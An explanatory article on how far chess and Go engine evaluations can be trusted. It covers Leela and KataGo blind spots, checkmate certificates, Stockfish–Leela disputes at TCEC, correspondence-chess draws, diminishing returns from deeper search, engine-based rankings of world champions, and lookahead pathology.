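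Sandmann and colleagues tested far more positions, and their results are much more favourable to Leela. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which its network, without search, picks the wrong move even though an earlier stage of its calculation had the right one. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice. Leela played the correct first move in 53.7% of the puzzles with 8 nodes, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. It did not solve 71 of the puzzles at any of the node budgets they tried.

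These puzzles are easier for the search than Plaskett's. The median prior of the winning move was 15.9%, and the researchers kept only puzzles in which the network clearly favored each of the player's later moves. In a separate test with Leela's training settings, the search missed 49 puzzles, mostly because the network evaluated the position after the winning move as lost, so the move received few visits. A person who relies on Leela for an ordinary tactical puzzle will therefore seldom go wrong, but the errors are concentrated in positions where its evaluation is badly wrong.

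### Retraining KataGo on a single problem

If a network misjudges a position, one remedy is to change the network. David Wu, who created KataGo, tried this on a problem from the Igo Hatsuyōron, a Japanese collection that Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki compiled in 1713 for the best students at his school. Problem 120 covers the whole board, and many people consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It features a string of more than a dozen stones that would be effectively lost in an ordinary game. The opponent could capture them immediately, but capturing them at the wrong time loses a larger fight.

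In a podcast interview adapted in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu called a normally trained program "basically hopeless" on this problem. Searching longer helps little because the network doesn't learn from the search. Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), a web page by people who study the problem, compares a Go program to a patient who can't form new memories. After exploring one line, the program keeps the result but doesn't carry any understanding over to the next line, as a person would. The network can therefore repeat the same misjudgement throughout the tree.

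Wu described the retraining in *Updates and a New Run*, on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that hosted the project. KataGo trained for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70% of its self-play games from positions in the problem. Many of these came from lines that people had already analyzed, but Wu did not tell KataGo which moves they thought best. It did not rediscover a strange move found by human analysts until the last few days of training. It also suggested three new moves. Black won by three points in the best known human line, but KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two with the new moves.

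The retrained network still made large errors in some lines and needed tens of thousands of playouts in others to settle on what seemed to be the right move. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, a Go player posting as Friday9i later described another 11 months of training. Thomas Redecker, an amateur who had studied the problem for years, looked for positions that each new version misjudged. Friday9i added these to the training until KataGo handled them, and Redecker then found more.

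The result, from February 2022, is a 205-move line that White wins by one point. Redecker's website, Igo Hatsuyôron 120, calls the problem "potentially" solved and warns that a crucial move may still be missing. It reports that KataGo found the line in under four months and did not change it in seven more months of training. That stability is encouraging, but the network may still have a blind spot. Redecker's attempts to find mistakes are better evidence, because they came from outside the program and his earlier attempts had often succeeded.

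### What a forced checkmate proves

For the original version of Plaskett's puzzle, Stockfish returned +5.44, with a standard deviation of 1.86 pawns over the five runs. This score strongly indicates that White is winning, but it is still an estimate. For the corrected version, Stockfish reported a forced checkmate, which a certificate can confirm without relying on Stockfish.

The checkmate also proves all the earlier estimates wrong. Leela evaluated White as several pawns behind after searching 60 million nodes, and so did Stockfish before it searched deeply enough to find the mate. Comparing the two engines at that stage would not have revealed the error, because they agreed despite being very different.

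A full certificate of a checkmate must include an answer to every reply Black could make. When Stockfish announces a checkmate, it displays only one reply for Black at each turn, so the announcement alone is not a certificate. A single missed reply can refute a solution, as happened with van Breukelen's original, which worked against all the defences he had considered.

The size of a certificate follows from a rule that *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) sets out. At the attacker's turn, one winning move is enough. At the defender's turn, every legal move needs an answer, so the work for each of them adds up. If Black has r replies at every turn and makes k moves before the checkmate, the certificate contains r^k separate lines:

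| Black's replies at each turn | Checkmate in 5 (4 black moves) | Plaskett's puzzle (14 black moves) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 81 | 4.8 million |
| 5 | 625 | 6.1 billion |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 trillion |

These are upper limits for a given number of replies. Many defences lose sooner, and different move orders can lead to the same position, which needs only one answer. Checks also leave Black few legal moves, but Black has more freedom once they stop. Maharaj and colleagues don't give the size of the complete certificate for Plaskett's puzzle.

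A person could check the 81 lines by hand. Checking millions takes a program, but a simple one that applies only the rules of chess is enough. This is still far less work than searching every line. If both sides had three moves at every turn, there would be about 7 × 10^13 lines of 29 single moves, compared with 4.8 million in the certificate.

Some programs search directly for a proof that a position is won. Proof-number search counts the unresolved positions it would still have to prove are wins. It adds these counts at the defender's turns, takes the smallest at the attacker's, and next examines the position that seems to bring the proof closest to completion. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) combines such counts with MCTS. In principle, this could direct more visits to a line with few defences even when the network evaluates it poorly.

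The forced checkmate in Plaskett's puzzle proves that the knight check wins, but not that the other moves are mistakes. Taking the pawn might also win, more slowly. To rule that out, someone would have to show that Black can avoid losing whatever White plays afterwards. If the best Black can do is draw, that proof can't end with White being checkmated, so it may have to continue until the game is clearly drawn or reaches a tablebase. Leela's failure to find a win there in 55 million nodes doesn't show whether one exists.

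Certificates are even harder to produce in Go. The 205-move line for problem 120 gives each player about 100 turns. If the opponent had only two replies worth considering on each turn, a proof for one side could contain more than 10^30 lines. Establishing the exact score would also take two proofs, one that White can win by at least a point and one that Black can stop White from winning by more. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that nobody had rigorously solved Go even on a 6×6 board.

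## Stockfish against Leela: disputes with no proof on either side

No proof settles most of the positions that players argue about, and sometimes two of the strongest engines disagree about them. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online contest between programs, makes these disagreements visible by showing both engines' evaluations during each game. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists eleven finals between 2019 and 2025 in which Stockfish beat Leela.

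A final lasts 100 games. The organizers choose the openings, and the engines play each one twice, swapping colours. Many openings are deliberately risky or unbalanced because, according to The Spectator, engines this strong seldom play a decisive game otherwise.

### Leela's +2.25 and Stockfish's +0.42

In game 63 of the 2019 final, Leela had White in a French Defence and had given up two pawns for space and attacking chances. On move 20 it put a bishop on g6, where Black could capture it. Stockfish had predicted that White would win the pawns back instead. Leela scored the position at +2.25, while Stockfish took the bishop and showed +0.42. After the queens came off, Leela was three pawns down with a score of +4.35, and Stockfish's own score turned against it only around then. Leela won, and the black rook that the bishop move had shut in on h8 never moved.

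Leela Chess Zero's *Leela BOOMS Stockfish and TCEC Superfinal. She is leading with 2 points!* describes Stockfish as blind to the trapped rook, since it takes a huge amount of calculation to establish that a piece will stay out of play. This is plausible, because the 2019 version of Stockfish had no neural network. But the win doesn't prove that +2.25 was right on move 20. Stockfish rated Black's position as nearly level when it chose its next moves, and a defender with a more accurate evaluation might have found better ones. The same doubt arises whenever the engine that misjudges a position also has to defend it.

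### What +1 means

Some of the gap between +2.25 and +0.42 could also be a difference of scale. In 2019 Leela's displayed score s, in pawns, corresponded to an expected score of

E = 0.5 + arctan(s / 2.907) / 3.096

For +2.25 this gives 71%, which could mean winning 42 games in 100 and drawing the rest. Leela's evaluation therefore meant a large advantage but not a certain win. Stockfish's +0.42 is about 54% on Lichess's curve, which is only a rough guide here because it comes from human games. The two estimates still differed by about 17 percentage points.

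In version 15.1, released in 2022, the Stockfish team replaced a scale tied to the value of a pawn with the present one, in which +1.00 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. If nearly all the other games are draws, that is an expected score of about 75%, which the 2019 version of Leela would have displayed as +2.84. A spectator who saw the two numbers side by side might wrongly conclude that the engines had evaluated the position differently.

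The new definition also makes the number testable. If Stockfish plays itself from many positions that it scores at +1.00, the side with the advantage should win about half the games. However, this would only confirm that the scores are accurate on average for games between engines of its strength.

A difference in the engines' chosen moves is often better evidence of a real dispute than a difference in their scores, because converting scores from one scale to another never changes which move an engine ranks first. In game 63, Leela's scoring scale can't explain why it chose the bishop move over winning back the pawns. But engines also choose different moves when two are almost equally good, so a difference in moves isn't conclusive either.

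### Disputes that ended in a win

The final of season 20, in early 2021, included an opening that Stockfish had long had trouble evaluating. Black captures a rook in the corner, and White gets an attack on the king. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler recalls studying it about three years earlier. AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 77.3%, slightly closer to a win than to a draw. Stockfish 9 rated Black's position as defensible until it had searched very deeply, then showed a clear advantage for White. Sadler noticed that it was slow to find a bishop sacrifice on g6 followed by an attack down the h-file, and assumed that this explained the delay.

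White won both TCEC games from this opening. Stockfish won the first, and Leela won the second against a newer Stockfish with a neural network. In the second game, Stockfish scored White's advantage at only 0.40 after Black's 25th move, but at 2.13 after White's 28th. AlphaZero's evaluation has good support here, although two games are a small sample. Different engines won with White, so the result doesn't depend on one of them being the better player. Stockfish's deeper search also moved its score towards AlphaZero's, which is more informative than a search that repeats the engine's first score.

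Leela's judgement was worse in game 49 of the same final. In a position that had seemed headed for a draw, it moved its king into the corner, which allowed a knight sacrifice. Stockfish had predicted a solid rook move instead. Leela's planned defence to the sacrifice failed because of a queen move. Sadler found that Leela chose the king move no matter how deeply he let it search, so running the same engine for longer wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

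Some later disputes ended in positions that a tablebase covers. *Season 24 superfinal statistics* (2023), a post on the TCEC blog My TCEC Experience, describes a queen ending that lasted 60 moves. Stockfish was a pawn ahead, and its score rose from 1.7 to around 200, which is how it shows a tablebase win, while Leela's was still under 1. The same blog's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) recounts game 94, in which Stockfish's score jumped on move 57 while Leela's stayed near zero. Leela gave up a pawn on move 64, and by then Stockfish's main line showed a win. Leela's score began to change only on move 71, and the game ended as a tablebase win for Stockfish.

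The tablebase confirms that the final position was won, but it doesn't settle whether Stockfish was already winning on move 57 or whether Leela, which scored the position as level, lost a drawn game by giving up the pawn. Stockfish wasn't always right that season. In another game it appeared to be winning for a while, but Leela held a draw with a rook against a queen.

### Following a line until the engines disagree

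One way to investigate a dispute is to follow the line that one engine recommends and score the position after each move with the other. A poster called jp did this in the TalkChess thread *Leela outplays SF Dev in a position that SF evaluates as draw* (2019). In one position, Leela gave Black an advantage of 1.17 pawns after searching more than 200 million nodes, while Stockfish gave Black an advantage of 0.12.

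jp followed Leela's main line for fifteen moves and reached a position that Stockfish scored as exactly level, provided White captured a pawn. Leela's line continued with a king move instead. After that king move, Stockfish also gave Black an advantage, of 1.10. The engines agreed about where Leela's line led, and disagreed about whether White had to play it. jp thought that most apparent disputes between the two were of this kind and that they would usually agree if given enough time.

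This method replaces a vague question about a whole position with a concrete one about a single move, often nearer the end of the game. It can still fail if both engines misjudge the position where the lines divide. jp therefore also tried other branches and kept reaching tablebase draws. This suggested, but didn't prove, that the original position was a draw too.

Another poster had Leela play Black against BrainFish, a version of Stockfish, from an earlier position in the same game, and Leela won. jp traced the loss to a pawn move by BrainFish. Before that move, Stockfish at depth 39 scored the position as level and recommended a different pawn move. After it, Stockfish gave Black an advantage of 0.56 that seemed to grow. BrainFish may therefore have lost because of its own play rather than the position.

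The moves behind such a disagreement can differ by only one square, as in game 97 of season 20. Stockfish, playing White, evaluated the position at 4.21, while Leela, whose plan was to bring its king to the centre to stop a passed pawn, gave only 0.86. Seven moves later, Stockfish moved its king to a2, and its score was 6.15 against Leela's 0.88. Leela's search had concentrated on moving the king to b2 instead. The king on a2 left b2 free for White's queen to attack a black pawn a few moves later. This forced Black's rook into passive defence, and Stockfish won.

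### Changing the position and playing it out

Sometimes a human expert doubts the engine. In game 86 of season 24, Stockfish had given up a rook for a minor piece and had attacking chances against an exposed king. Sadler (2025), in *The smallest details*, thought this was good compensation but was surprised by Stockfish's evaluation of 2.35. He found that about two points of it depended on a black pawn being on h6. On Stockfish's new scale, 2.35 means a much better than even chance of winning, so without the pawn on h6 Stockfish would have rated the position close to level instead of probably winning. Stockfish won the pair of games from that opening.

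Sadler met a similar puzzle in game 8 of TCEC season 28. Stockfish scored the position at 1.81, and at 1.85 a few moves later, but he thought White was only somewhat better. He collected human games with the same pawns in the centre and had engines look for the turning points. White's advantage often shrank or vanished when the players exchanged queens. When he removed the queens from the TCEC position and had engines play it out, every game ended in a draw.

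This suggested that Leela should have moved its queen to h4 on move 28 to offer an exchange. Sadler found that White could refuse by moving the queen to b3, attacking a weak pawn and driving Black's queen back. White won one of his games from this line, a long struggle between Stockfish and another engine, Torch. He then changed the position by putting a black pawn back on a7 from a5, so that it protected the weak pawn. White now had only a slight advantage, and the engines held Black's position every time.

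These experiments show what Stockfish's score depends on, and they support the score better than another search would. If the score had been a quirk of the evaluation, moving the pawn might have changed it without changing the results of the games. But the players in Sadler's games were engines too, and if they all overlook a good defence, Black will keep losing no matter how many games they play. For the same reason, Stockfish playing both sides is a weaker test than Stockfish playing an unrelated engine.

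### What a match result shows

Many TCEC results depend on the engines' own evaluations, so they are a less neutral way to settle arguments between engines than they seem. A draw rule ends a game early if both engines score it as close enough to level. In the season 24 final, 64% of the games were draws, and 55% of all games ended under this rule. Another 19% ended by tablebase and 18% by checkmate, which doesn't depend on anyone's evaluation. My TCEC Experience's *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) gives 45% for the draw rule in the next final, where half the games were draws.

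The rule can affect how long a game lasts. Games 89 and 90 of season 25 followed the same moves into an ending with equal numbers of pieces. The first went on until move 92 because Leela's score stayed too high for the rule to apply, and the second stopped at move 49. The engines' agreement ended both games as draws. If both engines wrongly score a won position as level, the rule will record a draw.

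Other results are more obviously wrong about the position, even though they are correct under the contest rules. Two games after its win with the trapped rook, Leela reached a seven-piece ending that was a tablebase win, but it had access only to tablebases with up to six pieces, failed to find the winning method and drew. In season 28, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Leela lost a drawn position on time, probably because of a bug.

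A match measures how well the players perform, but it takes many games to do so reliably. Leela was leading the 2019 final by 33 to 31 after 64 games, but Stockfish won it by 50.5 to 49.5. Stockfish also won the season 24 final, by 52 to 48. If we treat the games as independent, that score has a standard error of about three points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Swapping colours reduces the error somewhat. Stockfish's 58.5 to 41.5 win in season 27 is much harder to attribute to chance.

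An engine that clearly wins a match may still be the worse judge of a particular kind of position. Sadler's *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes Leela in the 2020 final as dangerous with White in structures from the French, the Benoni and the King's Indian, and Stockfish as devastating in open Sicilians. Anyone who always trusted the higher-rated engine would have relied on the wrong one in some openings.

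We can learn more about a position from a pair of games, because swapping colours partly separates the effect of the opening from the strength of the engine. If one engine wins with White and draws with Black, it probably played better. If White wins both games, the opening may be winning for White. White won both games in seven pairs in season 17 and fourteen in season 27. These results don't prove that the openings were winning, because both engines could have missed the same defence, and the second game often departs from the first within a few moves.

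### Agreement between engines that share data

If the engines are independent, agreement between them is strong evidence. Suppose that each has to decide whether 1,000 difficult positions are won, and that each gets 50 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong in only two or three positions. The table shows what happens if Stockfish repeats some of Leela's errors:

| Positions both engines get wrong | Positions both get right | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
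|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (unrelated errors) | 902.5 | 0.3% |
| 25 (half of Leela's errors) | 925 | 2.6% |
| 50 (all of Leela's errors) | 950 | 5.0% |

In the last row, asking the second engine adds nothing.

The two engines have been sharing training data since 2021. In *The importance of open data* (2021), Leela's developers announced that Stockfish was using a network trained on their data. According to the Stockfish team's notes on version 14, released that year, the network learned from billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. By version 18, in 2026, the team had built a training process that can use over 100 billion of Leela's evaluations. Training one network to reproduce another's judgements, a form of distillation, can pass on errors along with knowledge.

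This makes Leela's near-total agreement with Stockfish 18 about Park's 1,661 openings weaker evidence that both engines are right. If Leela's network systematically misjudges some type of position, Stockfish's network could easily have learned the same mistake. Both engines may still be right, and most of those openings are familiar from human play.

The engines still search very differently, so their agreement that a sacrifice fails for a concrete reason is stronger evidence than their agreement about a slow middlegame in which neither search gets near a result. The late disputes in seasons 24 and 27 are consistent with this, since both were endings in which Stockfish found a win that Leela's score didn't reflect. A disagreement between engines with so much training in common may therefore be a useful sign that one search has found something the other missed.

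According to *My TCEC Experience*, score gaps as large as the one in game 94 are quite rare in recent finals. Both engines have become much stronger, which would bring their scores closer to the truth and so to each other. Shared data would also bring their scores closer, even where both are wrong. We can't tell from the rarity of such gaps how much is due to strength and how much to shared data.

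### Correspondence chess and the near-universal draw

Correspondence chess raises the same question about whole games. Players have days for each move, send their moves through a server and may use any engine. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the effect of engines in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards needed only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

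One explanation is that the players, with their engines' help, hardly ever make a mistake that changes the result. If the starting position is a draw, as most people believe and as it turned out to be in checkers and Othello, near-perfect play would produce these results. The other explanation is that the engines all misjudge the same positions. If every available engine scores a winning move as level, a player won't try it, and the opponent won't notice having allowed it.

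Edwards' earlier games show that this second possibility is real. In one, he reached a position where a published opening book recommended castling. Engines of the time also preferred castling because it kept an extra pawn, but the resulting ending was a draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending that he won. In a 2017 game, he won with a bishop move that humans and engines had overlooked because it seemed to let Black win a piece. The point of the move became clear only several moves later, when a second bishop move sacrificed the piece for an attack.

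When Edwards later checked his old games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. Players in the 1990s and 2010s might also have thought their games were close to perfect. Engines are still improving. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 wins four times as many game pairs as it loses against version 17. But tests like this usually use unbalanced openings and little thinking time, so they don't show that version 17 would lose a correspondence game from a normal opening.

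If today's engines often missed wins in ordinary positions, we would expect some players to find those wins by using a different engine, searching for longer or following a plan of their own. Finding one could earn a player a world title, yet wins are extremely rare. The more likely explanation is that results are near-perfect, unless every engine has the same blind spots and humans find them very hard to spot. But the engines' individual evaluations could still be wrong. A drawn position may allow twenty moves that keep the draw, and a game can also end in a draw when one player allows a win and the other misses it.

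In the world final, Edwards tried to beat Sergey Osipov by manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He wanted to induce Black to advance a pawn to b3, after which he expected to win by doubling his rooks on the other side of the board. Getting the pawn to b5 took him 37 moves. He believed he could force it one square further, but not before the fifty-move rule let Osipov claim a draw, so he changed plans, and the game was drawn. Nobody has shown that his original plan would have won, but Edwards thinks long manoeuvres of this kind may be the main chance humans have left against the engines.

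## When more depth improves the verdict and when it does not

Correspondence players let their engines run for days because a longer search usually finds better moves. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, includes a match of 1,000 games between two copies of the engine. One copy had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the other had eight times as much. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five, a lead of 218 Elo points.

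### What extra time is worth

The gain from doubling the time shrinks as games get longer. In ten-second games, two related matches suggest that eight times as much time is worth about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. In 60-second games, a doubling is worth about 73 points.

Part of this decline comes from the rating scale. Strong engines draw most of their games from balanced openings, and draws narrow the rating gap between them. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, an engine that convincingly wins a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws gains a lead of only about 60 points. The choice of openings matters just as much. In 60-second games, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 72 points from ordinary openings and by 164 from openings that favour one side.

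The Stockfish project measures how much extra time an older version needs to play as well as a newer one. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and about 16 times as long in 60-second games. Extra time is a poorer substitute for a better engine in the longer games, presumably because a longer search fixes a smaller share of the older version's remaining errors.

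Engines also differ in how much they gain from extra time. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) found that AlphaZero's strength rose faster with thinking time than did the strength of the Stockfish of the day, although AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million.

People who quote an engine's verdict usually give its search depth instead of its search time, but depth is a poor measure of effort. An engine that examined every sequence of nine single moves would find any forced checkmate in five. Stockfish discards more than 90% of moves and follows others beyond the stated depth, so it misses some short checkmates until the depth is high. Newer versions discard more. In one search from the starting position, Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach depth 30, while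 Stockfish 17 examined 6.3 million.

A display setting can change how strongly an engine plays at a given depth. Many analysts ask an engine for its five best moves instead of one. At a fixed depth of 18, this makes Stockfish 64 points stronger, because it does more work before reaching that depth. With a fixed amount of time, the same setting makes it about 235 points weaker, because it spends time on moves it won't play.

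### How often another ply changes the move

Match results don't show how often a longer search changes its mind about a particular position. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, measured this with two engines, Crafty and the much stronger Rybka. They took more than 40,000 positions from world championship games and searched each to every depth from 2 to 12 plies, where a ply is a single move by one side. The table shows how often the preferred move changed when they added one more ply:

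| Ply added | Crafty, score 0 to +1 | Crafty, score above +2 | Rybka, score 0 to +1 | Rybka, score above +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 36.0% | 37.4% | 28.6% | 22.4% |
| 6th | 32.3% | 26.6% | 25.4% | 16.4% |
| 9th | 27.8% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 12th | 23.2% | 17.9% | 19.0% | 12.2% |

The verdicts became more stable with depth, and the stronger engine's verdicts changed less often. But in fairly level positions, searching to the twelfth ply still changed Crafty's preferred move almost a quarter of the time.

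Many of these changes were returns to an earlier choice. Only about a third of Crafty's changes at the twelfth ply, or 7.5% of the positions, produced a move it had not preferred at any shallower depth. At the fourth ply, the figure was 26%. In 1985, the computer scientist Monty Newborn hypothesized that the rating gain from each extra ply falls in proportion to how often the move changes. Ernst Heinz, who wrote the chess program DarkThought, objected that a program could switch between a few good moves forever without getting stronger, so he preferred to count only new choices.

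Neither count measures whether the new move is better. When several moves are about equally good, a tiny change in score can reorder them, which may be why level positions had the most changes. An engine's sticking with a move is also weak evidence that the move is right, since Leela persisted in an error in a pawn ending.

### Ranking champions with a weaker engine

An average over thousands of engine verdicts may be useful even if many of them are wrong. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) uses this idea to rank fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. The chess engine Crafty searched more than 37,000 positions from their championship matches, mostly to 12 plies. Guid and Bratko recorded how far Crafty's evaluation of each move played fell below that of its preferred move, then averaged these losses for each player. They excluded the first twelve moves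 of each game and any position in which, by Crafty's evaluation, both the move played and the preferred move left one side more than two pawns ahead.

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first in Guid and Bratko's comparison of world champions. They pointed out that he tended to reach simple positions, in which all the champions made fewer errors. When they estimated how the players would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

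Crafty's rating was about 2620, below that of many of the players it was used to judge. The computer scientist Søren Riis argued on these grounds in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006) that the method measured who played most like Crafty. Crafty limited to 12 plies would top its own list with an average loss of zero, and a much stronger engine would score worse because it would often choose different moves.

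Riis gave examples of great moves that Crafty rated below other moves. Crafty put Bobby Fischer's rook capture on h5 against Bent Larsen 0.41 pawns below another move, although Riis considered the capture the only clear win. It put Garry Kasparov's bishop move to h6 against Nigel Short more than two pawns below its top choice and outside its top twenty. Riis thought the bishop move was crushing and possibly the only winning move.

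Guid and Bratko replied with a calculation. Suppose each position has one best move and N inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability P, the engine finds it with probability E, and both choose at random among the inferior moves when they go wrong. The engine will then agree with the player in a share of positions equal to

P × E + (1 − P) × (1 − E) / N

The second term covers cases where the player and the engine make the same mistake. With ten inferior moves and an engine that is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree with the engine on 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of moves. These scores are lower than the players' true accuracy, but their order is correct, and the weakest player gains no advantage from being only as accurate as the engine.

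The calculation assumes that the engine is equally reliable for every player, which Riis disputed. Random errors preserve the ranking, but errors that affect one style more than another can reverse it. Suppose the best of the three players steers the game into complicated positions, where the engine is right only 60% of the time. That player's measured score is then 54.4%, below the second player's 56.6%.

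### Testing the ranking at other depths and with other engines

In *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?* (2007), Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez then tested the ranking by repeating the analysis at every depth from 2 to 12. Capablanca and Kramnik stayed near the top, and Max Euwe and Steinitz stayed at the bottom. They also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions from each player's games, and Capablanca's score, averaged over all depths, was the best in 96 of them. The order of the players in the middle was less stable. The journal version, by Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008), limits its conclusion to pairs of players whose scores differ significantly.

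"How Trustworthy Is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?" argues that a stronger engine would probably rank the champions similarly, because searching deeper makes an engine play much better and hadn't changed the order. The computer scientist Ken Thompson had found in 1982 that one extra ply added more than 200 rating points. If Crafty gives Capablanca the same place at two plies as at twelve, the ranking can't depend much on the engine's strength.

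The ranking of players could still depend on errors that Crafty makes at every depth. The researchers found that scores from shallow searches were off by about the same amount for each player, but they had no true scores to compare with, so they used Crafty's own scores at depth 12. If Crafty undervalued Kasparov's attacks at both two plies and twelve, this comparison would not reveal the error.

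Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports a better test, with analyses by Shredder and two versions of Rybka, all stronger than Crafty. Every engine at every depth put Capablanca ahead of a control group of other champions, followed by Euwe and then Steinitz. Rybka 3 also ranked all fourteen champions. It put Kasparov ahead of Anatoly Karpov, which Crafty had never done, and rated Fischer significantly higher than Crafty had.

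The reply therefore holds for the large differences, but the changes for Kasparov and Fischer give Riis some support. The four engines could still share a bias toward quiet play, since all of them used alpha-beta search and largely hand-designed evaluations. Even with a perfect engine, a player who avoids difficult positions will lose fewer points per move. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* makes the same objection, noting that a tactician may choose difficult positions because they offer the best chance of winning.

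### An average and a single move

A large error about one move hardly affects a player's average. If an engine wrongly scores one brilliant move in a sample of 500 as a two-pawn loss, its verdict on that move is off by two pawns, but the player's average loss rises by only 0.004 pawns. In the 2006 championship match, Kramnik lost an average of 0.122 pawns per move and his opponent Veselin Topalov 0.133, so about three such errors against Kramnik would close the gap. Errors that fall equally on both players would not affect it.

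A position from the 1961 match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal shows how much an engine's verdict can vary with depth. Crafty chose to capture on d5 with the bishop at every depth from 2 to 7. It switched to a rook move at depth 8, back to the capture at 9, to a different rook move at 10 and back to the capture at 11. At depth 12 it chose a knight retreat to c7, the move Tal had played in the game, which he won. Over the same depths, Crafty's score went from almost a pawn and a half away from equality to almost exactly level.

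Crafty ranked another move above Tal's knight move at every search depth below 12. It ranked the knight move first at depth 12, but might have switched back to a capture at depth 13. Tal's win doesn't prove that the knight move was best either.

Different engines also disagree, even at the same depth. Guid and Bratko had ten program versions search to 12 plies from a position in a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca. The scores ranged from −0.35 to +0.20. Two versions of Shredder gave −0.35 and 0.00, a difference of more than half that range.

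### Games in which looking further ahead makes things worse

So far the extra depth has helped on average. But in the early 1980s, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which deeper minimax searches chose worse moves. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes this work. In the simplest of these games, every position has the same number of moves and the game lasts a fixed number of turns. The designer assigns each final position a win or a loss at random, independently of its neighbours.

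A small calculation shows how the errors grow. Suppose there are two moves in every position, and let p be the probability that the player about to move can win. That player loses only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win, which happens with probability p². If p is the same at every level, then

p = 1 − p²

and p is about 0.618. Now suppose the engine looks some way ahead and evaluates each position it reaches as won or lost, with a small probability e of being wrong each time. One level further up, there are three cases:

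| Moves that let the opponent win | How often | Correct verdict | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 38.2% | Lost | About 2e |
| One | 47.2% | Won | About e |
| Neither | 14.6% | Won | About e² |

When both moves lose, an error about either one makes the position look won, so the risk doubles. When only one move wins, the verdict depends on judging that move correctly. When both win, the engine has to misjudge both, and this is rare enough to ignore. Adding up the cases gives

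0.382 × 2e + 0.472 × e ≈ 1.24e

which is the same as 2pe. The error rate grows by about 24% at each level, so after ten levels an error rate of 1% becomes about 8%. (With the small terms included, it is 7.5%.) An engine that evaluated the position directly would be wrong 1% of the time, and one that looked ten moves ahead with the same evaluation would be wrong about eight times as often.

Deeper search can make the verdict worse because minimax chooses the move with the best score, and a losing move can easily have the best score if the engine has overrated it. Each extra level gives the engine more chances to make this mistake.

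### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess has more moves per position than this game, which should make the problem worse. The same calculation gives a growth factor of 1.6 per level with five moves per position, and 2.6 with thirty, a typical number for chess. If chess behaved like these games, a search of even a few plies would be useless.

In chess, however, neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. If White is a rook ahead, White is usually still winning a few moves later, and several different moves keep the win. The case in the last row of the table is therefore much more common, and in that case an engine with a 1% error rate errs about once in 10,000 positions. Later researchers built artificial games in which each move adds to or subtracts from a running total, so that neighbouring positions have similar values. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that this similarity was enough to remove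 the pathology from minimax.

A finer evaluation also helps. In the calculation, the engine can only rate a position as won or lost, so a narrow misjudgement counts the same as a gross one. If a chess engine scores one move at +40 and another at +600, it chooses the second, where an error large enough to hide a loss is much less likely than at +40.

In 2010 Nau and colleagues brought these explanations together. They found the pathology strongest in games with many moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions and a coarse evaluation. It was not widespread in real games, but they found it in some parts of chess and some versions of Kalah, a game related to awari.

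The calculation also assumes that the search never reaches the end of the game and that its evaluation is no more accurate at the positions it reaches than at the position where it starts. Neither assumption holds in the small endings where extra search removed almost all of Leela's errors.

### More time for Monte Carlo tree search

To test whether MCTS could suffer from the same problem, Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a game with no draws. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the *critical rate*. At a rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1, every winning position has only one winning move. The program can generate positions as the search reaches them, so the right answer is always available, even in a very large game.

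Their main experiment used games 50 moves long, with two critical rates, three numbers of moves per position, two kinds of evaluation and five settings for how widely the search explores. For each of the 60 combinations, they generated 500 games and ran searches of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 passes. They drew the evaluations from the scores Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. They called a search pathological if it chose the right first move less often than with 10 passes.

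At a critical rate of 1, longer search led to worse choices in every combination tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and wide exploration, and in further tests at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Some searches chose well with about 100 passes and worse with 10,000. Alpha-beta search had the same problem in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 or more.

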